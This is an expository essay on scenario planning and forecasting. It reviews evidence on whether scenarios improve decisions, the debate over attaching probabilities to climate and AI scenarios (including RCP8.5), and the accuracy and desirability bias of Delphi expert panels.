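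Research on whether scenarios change people's thinking has produced conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which MBA students estimated ranges for uncertain quantities. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than they expect. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. That is probably an improvement, but wider ranges aren't necessarily well calibrated, and someone can widen them without learning anything about the future. Schoemaker also thought that scenarios widen ranges partly through the conjunction error, because the detail makes neglected futures seem credible.

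Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and judged Schoemaker's experiments the best evidence for an effect on individual thinking. The other studies they found are a mixed lot:

- Glick and colleagues surveyed 129 people in ten firms before and after scenario projects. Some of their ways of thinking changed slightly, but there was no control group, and the surveys came close together.
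- Zegras and Rayle ran similar surveys and found no evidence that participants' views had changed.
- Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on long-range investments in three field studies. Using several scenarios had no general effect on the experts' confidence. They became more or less confident in an investment depending on how well it did in the scenario they were considering. They did tend to prefer more flexible investments afterwards.
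- Sedor found that financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts when managers explained disappointing results with scenario-like stories about the future.

The last two results suggest that a scenario's content can matter more than whether scenarios are used at all. If people become more confident in whatever outcome a scenario favours, whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision.

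Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported a more favourable result in 2013. In their experiment, scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Such experiments have to judge decisions before their outcomes are known, so this one supports the claim that people reason better during the exercise but doesn't show whether their organisations do better later.

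Frith and Tapinos say they are asking how scenario planning works, rather than whether it does, so it would be a mistake to cite their paper as proof of better results. They use realist synthesis, a method for finding what makes an intervention work and under which conditions. For example, a camera in a car park might reduce theft by deterring thieves or by reminding drivers to lock their cars. They combine published accounts of scenario planning with their own experience of running it, and the outcome they try to explain is a change in how managers think.

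Balarezo and Nielsen found only two studies offering evidence that scenario planning improves results. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared British firms that did and didn't use scenarios in two industries, water supply and IT consulting. The European Environment Agency reports in its main text that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in both industries. But its bibliography, which draws on an earlier review, reports mixed results for the water companies and higher profits for the IT firms. Balarezo and Nielsen call the support mild because the sample was small and the researchers didn't control for other differences between the firms. They also note that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

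Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because scenario exercises are expensive and profitable firms can more easily afford them. The other study, by Visser and Chermack (2009), relied on interviews with senior managers at nine companies, who were describing the benefits of something they had chosen to do.

The evidence for better results therefore consists of one small comparison and the opinions of managers at nine firms. Newer work adds little to this evidence. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) introduce four new articles and refer to the method's "proven advantages". One article examines company reports, one discusses intuition, one proposes a way to value investments, and one tells the story of a NASA centre. None compares the later results of organisations that used scenarios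 with those of similar organisations that didn't.

Scenario planning may well help, and the studies may be too weak to show it. Good evidence would be hard to get, since a twenty-year strategy takes twenty years to judge. But a large company could learn something sooner by randomly choosing which divisions use scenarios, then comparing how divisions with and without them cope with the next few surprises.

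### Where preference gets in

The four stories in a grid are supposed to be exploratory, but planners have to choose the axes by importance, which depends on what they care about. A labour ministry running the exercise about data centres might choose unemployment and wages as its axes, and then none of the four stories would need to mention an agreement.

Van 't Klooster and van Asselt saw this problem arise at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, where they attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project. The team consulted outsiders over several rounds to find the two most important forces to use as axes, but the outsiders largely rejected choosing only two. Some of the team then wanted to drop the axes once the stories were written, while others wanted to keep them. The project went ahead without agreement, and its publications treated the axes in different ways.

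Preference can also narrow the range of scenarios. Van Notten and colleagues found that half of 22 scenario studies contained no sharp break with the past. Balarezo and Nielsen list a liking for attractive futures and a reluctance to consider threatening ones among the reasons for such omissions. Managers may also reject a scenario that describes a threat they can do nothing about.

The names of Shell's scenarios revealed the planners' preferences. The two main worlds in the team's early work were the "Belle Epoque", named after the decades of European peace and prosperity before the First World War, and the "World of Internal Contradictions". In Andersson's account, multinational corporations come to dominate world trade in the first, while in the second governments regulate the oil industry and the big oil companies decline and die. Most Shell managers would have preferred the first. According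 to Jefferson, Wack and Newland still took a revised "New Belle Epoque" seriously in 1974, while most of the team thought the gloomier world more realistic. This looks like desirability bias, but Wack and Newland may simply have misjudged the evidence.

A planner can also favour one scenario by presenting it alongside implausible alternatives. In 1972 Wack's team wanted managers to accept that oil supply would be disrupted, so they wrote a second family of scenarios in which it wasn't. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to pump as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt them. Wack explains that seeing how improbable this was forced managers to recognise how disruptive the coming change would be. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining an alternative outcome reduced people's bias only if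 they found that alternative plausible. Giving readers several scenarios may therefore do little to keep their minds open if the alternatives to the main one are implausible.

Shell also used its crisis scenario outside the company. Turnbull argues that Shell presented it to the British government partly to discourage nationalisation and interference in its business, and to encourage energy saving instead. The warning about supply was sound, but the policies that came with it were still the ones that suited Shell.

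Clients bring preferences too, often as an "official future", the future that an organisation's leaders already assume in their plans. Wack advised planners to include something close to it, because managers who don't see their own outlook in any of the scenarios will probably reject them all. But they may then accept that scenario and ignore the rest. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign space programmes. Chermack and colleagues recount that the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected these in 2006 and wrote alternatives based on their traditional assumptions. The centre later took up one of the rejected ideas, a role linking NASA with commercial and international partners, so the exercise may still have had some effect.

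An organisation that writes its own scenarios for an outside audience has even more freedom. One of the articles that Chermack and colleagues introduce examines the climate scenarios of 24 major Australian companies. The companies used different temperature projections and data, and most gave little detail about their assumptions. An investor would struggle to tell whether a company had tested its business against a hard future or picked one in which it would do well.

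## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

An official might give an AI agreement a 50% chance because it happens in two of the four scenarios on a grid, but the grid's layout is not evidence of how likely an agreement is. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether scenario writers should prevent this mistake by supplying probabilities themselves.

### Forty scenarios, all "equally sound"

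In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* sorts them into four families. A1 is a world of fast growth and converging regions, A2 a divided world, B1 a clean and egalitarian one, and B2 a world of local solutions. Six scenarios illustrate the set. Three belong to A1, including A1FI, which relies heavily on fossil fuels. None assumes any new climate policy. Most of the writers defended the six as "equally sound", but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

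Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, attacked this position in *Nature* in 2001 and kept attacking it for years. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, treats risk as probability times consequence, so a politician weighing global warming against housing or clean water needs to know how likely each scenario is as well as how bad it would be. A ten-kilometre asteroid would be a catastrophe, but we don't all work on preventing one, because the odds are about one in 100 million a year.

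Schneider also assumes that people who are given no probabilities will make up their own. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the US Climate Change Science Program, many users of the IPCC's scenarios did this, either by treating each scenario as equally likely or by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. Counting scenarios gives arbitrary results. Someone who counts the four families gives A1 a 25% chance, while someone who counts the six illustrative scenarios gives it 50%, only because the IPCC chose to split that family into three.

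The remaining premise is that experts would guess better than politicians. Schneider thought some scenarios were easy to compare, and used to ask audiences whether B1 was more probable than A1FI. Of the thousands of people who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen chose B1. Schneider suspected that some IPCC members didn't want to admit that the scenario they liked less was the more likely one. If he was right, leaving out the probabilities let preference affect the scenarios.

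The show of hands looks less accurate today. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Measured from the same pre-industrial baseline, the IPCC's 2007 estimates come to roughly 2.3°C for B1 and 4.5°C for A1FI, so B1 is the closer match. Schneider's audiences may still have been right to doubt that the world would become egalitarian. But cheap solar panels can lower emissions without that, so a scenario's emissions can be more likely than its story.

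### The reply from the scenario writers

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, answered Schneider in *Nature* two months later. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, which are impossible for the twenty-first century. Population, income and technology also depend on one another, so an analyst can't combine them at will. Above all, future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. They feared that experts' probability estimates would hide this uncertainty.

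Forecasters give probabilities every day for events that happen only once, such as elections and treaties, and the Brier score can check those forecasts over many questions. The fact that a scenario can't be repeated is therefore not enough reason to withhold a probability. A sounder objection is that giving an exact probability can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, attribute this problem to the assumptions that a single probability or distribution can represent the uncertainty and that we know all the possible outcomes beforehand. They recommend stating only as much as the evidence supports, which may be a range or just the direction of change.

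Probabilities are harder, but still possible, to calculate when the variables depend on one another. Each probability has to account for what has already happened, as in the eight-step story about the banks. Nakicenovic had himself worked on studies that derived probability distributions for some of the forces behind emissions, including technology.

Human choice is the more serious difficulty, especially for users whose own decisions affect the outcome. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall can't control the world's emissions, so they can treat other people's climate policies as one more uncertainty. But a government negotiating those policies might hear from its advisers that very high emissions are unlikely because governments will probably act. If it concludes that it needn't act, its decision makes the forecast it relied on false. *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends keeping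 the user's own choices out of the scenarios and working out what follows from each choice, which amounts to asking for conditional forecasts.

### Choosing without agreed odds

Schneider's first premise has critics too. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual method as "predict-then-act", in which experts settle the probabilities and analysts then rank the options. Where experts can't agree, the paper suggests that analysts start from the options, look for the futures in which each one fails, and then ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the decision.

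The government that was considering an agency to inspect data centres could do this in a few lines. Suppose the full agency costs €50 million and saves €400 million if an agreement comes, while training twenty inspectors costs €5 million and saves €100 million. Without an agreement, neither saves anything. (All these figures are invented.) If the probability of an agreement is $p$, the expected net benefits in millions of euros are

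$$\text{agency: } 400p-50 \qquad \text{inspectors: } 100p-5$$

The inspectors are worth their cost when $p$ is above 5%, and the full agency is the better option only when $p$ is above 15%. Two officials who put $p$ at 7% and 14% can therefore agree to train the inspectors without settling their disagreement about $p$.

This narrows the dispute about probabilities but doesn't remove it. A minister who refuses to say whether the chance is above 5% still can't choose between the inspectors and doing nothing. Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach also involves subjective judgements, such as which futures and options to include.

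### Probabilities for stories

In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that writing detailed storylines without probabilities tends to make analysts overconfident, partly because the detail makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. They wanted projections designed around what a particular decision maker needs to know.

Their criticism applies most strongly to rich narratives, but these are also the hardest scenarios to give probabilities to, because someone has to define the class of futures each one represents. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests counting every future that resembles the narrative more than it resembles any other in the set, though people may still disagree about the boundaries. The review finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario is mainly about one quantity and weakest when it is mostly narrative. The IPCC started with narratives,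 but most users wanted only the emissions figures.

Experts can assign probabilities to figures such as carbon dioxide emissions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, had experts compare the likelihood of different ranges of emissions for 2100, two at a time. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly didn't think all emission levels were equally likely.

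Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin defended the other tradition in 2014. They treat plausibility as a separate standard from probability, with a different purpose. On this view, scenarios should help people see a problem differently, and an uncomfortable scenario may do this better than one they already expect.

That defence of scenarios is good in a workshop, where the participants know what they are reading, but weaker once a story reaches the public. In 2002 a Pentagon office asked Global Business Network, Schwartz's consultancy, for a scenario of abrupt climate change. The consultants described a plausible worst case, in which Europe cools by 6°F by 2020 and shortages of food, water and energy drive 400 million people to migrate. They gave no indication of how likely this was. *Global-Change Scenarios* recounts that the London *Observer* claimed in 2004 to have obtained the report secretly,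 and used it to criticise American climate policy. A stated probability might not have stopped the newspaper, but it would have helped readers judge whether the alarm was warranted.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The best-known misreading of a climate scenario involves RCP8.5, which comes from a later set. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues introduced four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010). Each is named for the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, combines a large population, slow technical progress and no climate policy with about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Researchers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so it was extreme even among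 those.

The pathways had no probabilities, but many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5, a high-end case, "business as usual", which most people will take to mean the future to expect if we carry on as we are. Researchers also had a good reason to use RCP8.5 often, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. This exploratory use doesn't require the pathway to be likely.

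Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in January 2020 to calling the RCP8.5 emissions pathway "business as usual". They estimated that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to label the pathway an unlikely worst case and include more plausible pathways beside it. They also warned that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme warming could make people give up.

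Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and argued that it was still the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, which hid a growing gap in emissions from fossil fuels. The early match is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways start close together and separate later. A better defence is that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than models assume, so concentrations could end up high even if people emit less than in RCP8.5. This is a reason to keep studying extreme warming, but it doesn't make a fivefold increase in coal use more likely.

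The IPCC's 2021 report noted that the highest-emission scenarios were considered unlikely, though it kept using them. In 2025, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues proposed a new generation of scenarios, in which the highest has lower emissions than its predecessor. They call the predecessor's emission levels implausible given cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. They still don't attach probabilities to the scenarios, but deciding where the plausible range ends is also a judgement of likelihood, and theirs removed the scenario that many studies had relied on.

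Publishing a number wouldn't necessarily have avoided the trouble. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus used forecasts of economic growth to put the chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5 at more than 35%. That estimate now looks far too high. But critics can at least trace it to its growth assumptions and dispute them, which is harder with a phrase like "business as usual".

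### Forecasts that change what they forecast

RCP8.5 may have become less likely partly because people found it frightening and supported policies to avoid it. Nobody knows how large this effect was, but if it was real, the warnings look wrong partly because people acted on them.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Some critics of *AI 2027* fear that a story about an AI race could help cause one in the same way.

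It might seem that no public forecast can be right if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this doesn't follow. Suppose that a forecaster announces probability $p$ of an AI race, and that governments react by preparing for one, so that the true probability becomes

$$q = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

If the forecaster announces 0.8, the true probability of a race is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, so the announcement was too high, even though it made a race more likely. An announcement of 0.2 raises the true probability to 0.32 and is too low. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.5, the solution to $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$.

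Grunberg and Modigliani's result is more general. If the true probability changes without jumps as the announced probability changes, at least one announcement must be accurate. A graph of the true probability against the announced one is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

A forecaster may have no accurate probability to announce if governments react suddenly once a warning passes some threshold. Suppose that governments ignore any warning of 50% or less, which leaves the chance of a race at 70%, but sign a treaty after any higher warning, which cuts it to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, because it causes the treaty, and any other forecast is too low, because no treaty is signed. The forecaster can still say that the chance is 70% without a treaty and 10% with one, and both estimates remain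 true whatever governments do.

Even where a correct forecast exists, there may be more than one, because announcing a forecast can change the outcome. Announcing a 5% chance that a bank will fail might keep depositors calm, while announcing 90% might start a run, and each forecast could prove accurate. The forecaster then can't use accuracy to decide which to announce, and has to choose which future to encourage.

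Brier's score also stops rewarding honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. In the example of the AI race, the expected score for announcing $p$ is

$$2\left[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\right]$$

The self-confirming forecast of 0.5 scores 0.50, while a forecast of 0 or 1 gets a better (lower) score of 0.40. A forecaster who cares only about the score could therefore announce that a race is certain, thereby raise its probability to 80%, and usually look right.

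*Global-Change Scenarios* points out that scenarios can change global emissions only if they strongly influence their users and those users strongly influence emissions. It also asks why changing behaviour should be a problem only for scenarios with probabilities, since a frightening story without a number can cause a panic too. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, think it is largely impossible to predict how people will respond to forecasts, but they see considerable scope for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. The problem may be greater for AI than for climate, because fewer people make the important decisions. A forecast that convinces a president and the heads of three laboratories could change the course of an AI race.

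### Two ways to present AI's future

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, follows the IPCC's older practice of not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Its team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take in each possibility and the decisions leading to it. The team began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. It discarded those of the 512 possible combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off.

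The team still judged likelihood when it discarded combinations as implausible, since that amounts to giving them a very low probability. The Centre for Future Generations' overview, *The future of AI*, also says that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", without giving a number. The team left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explains that these worlds are not unlikely, but that misuse matters more for policy. That is a reasonable choice for a set of warnings, but it means that the number of scenarios with a given feature can't show how likely the feature is. For example, the "Diplomacy" scenario doesn't have a 20% chance just because it is one of five.

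The methodology reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was 1.21. The centre's estimate for its take-off scenario, the fastest of the five, was also 1.21. Few readers would guess from the way the set presents the scenarios that forecasters' middle expectation for 2025 matched the fastest one on this measure. The match is little guide to later years, when the scenarios diverge much more.

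The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks panels of experts and experienced forecasters for numerical forecasts. Most of its questions concern single outcomes, but some cover whole scenarios. It gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute then asked what share of the panel would judge each scenario closest to reality at the end of 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario.

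This wording solves the problem of boundaries. Every future is closest to one of the three descriptions, so no single detail has to come true, and the later vote decides which one. But the answer isn't quite a probability. An expert could answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", or because they expect 23% of a split panel to choose it. The vote will also measure what experts think of AI in 2030, which may differ from what AI can do. And if AI advances fast in a way that fits none of the descriptions, experts will still have to choose one of the three.

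The institute has also used scenarios of this kind for conditional forecasts, asking economists and others to predict growth and employment if AI progress is rapid. A finance ministry can use such a forecast even if it disagrees with the panel about how likely rapid progress is.

### What the objections rule out

Two of the objections do rule out some kinds of probability. A scenario with no agreed boundaries can't have a probability, because nobody could say whether it had come true. A forecaster also can't announce a correct unconditional probability if people's reactions would make every possible number wrong. The first problem affects most published AI scenarios, though their authors could fix it by defining what counts as the scenario coming true. The second requires a sudden reaction from very influential people and is probably rare.

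The objection from human choice is a reason to give conditional probabilities. An American president deciding whether to negotiate has little use for the overall chance of a race, since it already includes a guess about what the president will do. It would help to know the chance of a race if the United States offers talks and the chance if it doesn't. Forecasters have to estimate the effect of the offer itself, because a gap between the two figures could just reflect the state of relations, as in the TikTok forecasts. The overall probability is the useful one for a hospital or a small country that can't affect the outcome.

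Weak evidence and disagreement among experts are reasons to give wide probability ranges and to show the spread of opinion instead of a single average. Swart and Petersen defend the IPCC's practice of letting different fields treat uncertainty differently, and AI planners could likewise vary their treatment of uncertainty within one document. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, could leave its ten stories without numbers but give each of its nine conditions a deadline and a probability. It could also estimate the chance of a binding agreement both if AI begins to speed up its own development and if it doesn't.

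## Delphi panels: how accurate they are and what desire does to them

Planners who want probabilities for AI's future often ask a panel of experts. In a meeting, experts may defer to the most senior person present, or stick to a view because they have already defended it. RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to avoid these problems. The experts answer separately over several rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. RAND's Dmitry Khodyakov and colleagues found about 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals.

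### How a panel converges

Khodyakov lists four features of a Delphi panel: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answer. For example, an organiser might ask seven experts how likely the United States and China are to agree on limits to AI training by 2030.

1. Each expert privately gives a probability and some reasons.
2. The organiser works out the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Everyone receives these figures, often with the reasons.
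3. The experts answer again. The organiser may ask anyone far from the median to explain why.
4. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number is over. The last median is the panel's forecast.

Two rounds might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Answers | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% | 10% | 5% and 40% |
| Round 2 | 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% | 10% | 8% and 20% |

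The gap between the quartiles has shrunk from 35 points to 12, so the panel looks much more confident. But its forecast is still 10%, so it will get the same Brier score as before. The table doesn't show why the experts moved. They may have read good arguments, or the one who said 60% may have known about secret talks and dropped to 30% only because everybody else seemed to disagree.

Real panels converge too. In the best-known early study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer questioned 82 people, 35 of them RAND staff, in six panels. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. One panel estimated when scientists would have an even chance of controlling hereditary defects by chemical means. At first, the quartiles were 1982 and 2033 and the median was 1993. A round later, the quartiles were 1989 and 2015 and the median was 2000. Gordon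 and Helmer had sharpened their questions between rounds, and could only conjecture that this had helped to narrow the range.

### Comparisons with averages and open discussion

A Delphi panel takes months, so it ought to beat cheaper ways of using the same people. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
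|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods. Much of Delphi's benefit may therefore come from having any sensible structure.

The tally favours Delphi, but it doesn't account for the size of the advantage in each study. Rowe and Wright also point out that many of the panellists were students and that many of the questions were almanac questions, which are factual questions whose answers the researcher could look up. These conditions are quite different from asking specialists about 2040. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the spread of a group's answers was a better guide to accuracy on short-range predictions than on almanac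 questions. This suggests that agreement among forecasters can be informative, but it doesn't show that agreement is still informative after an organiser has encouraged it.

Comparisons of Delphi with face-to-face discussion aren't always fair to the discussion groups either. In a 1966 experiment that Delphi's supporters often cited, Robert Campbell had graduate students forecast economic indicators, and the Delphi groups did better than the discussion groups. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) objects that Campbell's discussion groups, unlike a competent committee, had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. Sackman also cites a 1970 study in which people meeting face to face were substantially better than a Delphi group at estimating the work a software project would need.

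In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright report an experiment on which part of the procedure helps. People made forecasts, then revised them after seeing no feedback, a statistical summary, or other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes were the most likely to be improvements. An organiser who sends out only the median may therefore get more convergence and less learning. Wright and Rowe conclude in a later review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the group is mixed and minority opinions have some protection.

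### What became of the long-range forecasts

Researchers could check the answers in most of these experiments within months, but Gordon and Helmer's panels looked up to fifty years ahead. According to Time's *The Futurists*, the panels expected a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and a landing on Mars by 2000. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, lists artificial organs and automatic translation among RAND's successes, and also lists some failures. The panel expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

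Lists like this can make the panel look wise or foolish, depending on who picks the examples. Some items are also impossible to score. The median panellist gave "reliable weather forecasts" an even chance of arriving by 1975, but nobody had defined "reliable". The panel put the chance of another major war within 25 years at 25%. No such war came, but one outcome can't show whether 25% was right.

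Japan has a much better record to examine. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking a thousand or more experts when hundreds of technologies will arrive over the next thirty years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true fully or in part. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*, gives the results roughly twenty years after each survey:

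| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the 70% is therefore partial success. Expert panels put each topic into one of the three classes, and "partly realised" covered any topic that had come true in some respects or from some points of view. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, and all thirteen are in this class. One is that scientists will clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion, and many neuroscientists would question whether this had been even partly achieved by 2009.

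The panels also didn't compare the forecast year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to pin down. A technology expected in 1983 that arrived in 1989 would count as a success. Some dates slipped repeatedly. In the 1977 survey, the experts expected practical ways to stop cancer spreading by 1993. In the 1992 survey they expected them by 2007 or 2011, and in the ninth survey, published in 2010, they expected a drug by 2023. Other dates were far too late. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the experts expected that kind of livestock cloning in 2015. Yokoo thinks that a method built around the median is prone to this, because it can hide the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

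The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023), a newer follow-up with a more careful procedure, covers 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases, then sent the unclear cases to a network of experts, and expert panels made the final decisions. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true fully or in part.

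These results suggest that Japan's experts were good at naming technologies that would be at least partly realized within a few decades. They are little help in judging whether the predicted dates were reliable. The surveys also inform Japanese science policy, so some topics may have succeeded because the experts called them important and the government then funded them. Consistent with this, Yokoo finds that topics with low importance ratings were generally less likely to come true, though the experts may have given low ratings to topics they could see were unlikely to succeed.

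Kreling reported less favorable results in a smaller follow-up, *Should we trust the oracle?*, in which contributors to a 1969 Delphi study reviewed their own forecasts. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Sackman's critique

In 1974 RAND, which had invented the Delphi method, published a critique of it by Harold Sackman. He had examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in principle, and probably in practice. He wanted institutions to stop using it until experiments had validated it.

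One complaint was that Delphi collects snap judgements. As a panellist in a Bell Canada study, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in the results. The questions were often so vague that Sackman compared them to inkblots, in which each expert sees a different future. Expertise didn't seem to help much, since housewives and experts in another Bell Canada study gave much the same forecasts of social and technological change.

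The most serious complaint is that panellists treat the feedback as the "correct" answer and conform to it. Sackman retells a 1938 experiment in which the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to estimate the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave the same people membership figures for past years that were five times too high, and the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000. The party had about 35,000 members, so they had converged on a number that was far too high. The experiment shows that a narrow range of answers is little evidence of accuracy. It doesn't show that Delphi panels conform blindly, because McGregor's false figures were not a Delphi median and it was reasonable to trust them.

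Sackman also anticipated the difficulty with the Japanese follow-ups. If experts decide whether experts' forecasts came true, they are using opinions to check other opinions.

In 1975, Delphi's supporters filled most of an issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* with replies to Sackman's critique. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the critique vituperative and said it rested almost entirely on misconceptions. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but thought Sackman had confused bad applications with the method. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had misunderstood the purpose of Delphi, which is to find considered judgement rather than data.

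Goldschmidt's reply is partly fair. Sackman conceded that the verdict on most applications was "suggested, but not proven", and the experiments that Rowe and Wright later counted give Delphi some support on short-range questions. But if a panel's answers are considered judgement that shouldn't be tested against events, as Coates replied, then nobody should quote the panel's median as a forecast.

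### What panellists want

Panelists' wishes can shape a Delphi study before the panel makes any estimates. Gordon and Helmer first asked their science panel for breakthroughs that were "both urgently needed and feasible" within fifty years. They compiled their list of 49 items from the replies, so a breakthrough that was likely but unwelcome had no obvious way onto the list.

Panellists' wishes also seem to affect their estimates. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that panellists systematically gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted and lower ones to developments they didn't. The pattern fits desirability bias, but people may also come to want what they already think feasible, and an engineer who has spent a career on fusion power may both hope for it and know more about it than the rest of the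 panel. Comparing rival football fans largely avoided this problem, but a panel of specialists may all want the same thing.

Ecken and colleagues propose that organisers check, after collecting the answers, how far desirability has shifted them. In a much simplified version, suppose that six of ten panellists want an AI agreement and give it a 20% chance on average, while the other four are indifferent and give it 10%. The panel's average is 16%, and the check would show that up to six points of this may come from hope. Ecken and colleagues suggest reporting the check beside the ordinary results. This seems wiser than replacing 16% with 10%, since the six might include the people negotiating the agreement, who may know more about its chances.

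A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. If one expert's typical error is $\sigma$ and the correlation between any two experts' errors is $\rho$, then the typical error of the average of $n$ experts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 50 experts whose errors are unrelated, the error of their average forecast falls to $0.14\sigma$. If they share enough hopes and assumptions to raise the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, to 0.5, it falls only to $0.71\sigma$, and a million experts would barely reduce it further. Feedback can't reveal a shared hope, because every panellist sees that the others agree.

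Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, argue that organisers can reduce bias through better design. They treat desirability, question wording and any figures panellists see first as threats to the first round. In later rounds, the risks are that panellists join the majority or cling to their original view. Joining the majority speeds up convergence and clinging slows it down, so neither fast nor slow convergence shows that a panel is working well.

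### Asking about desire openly

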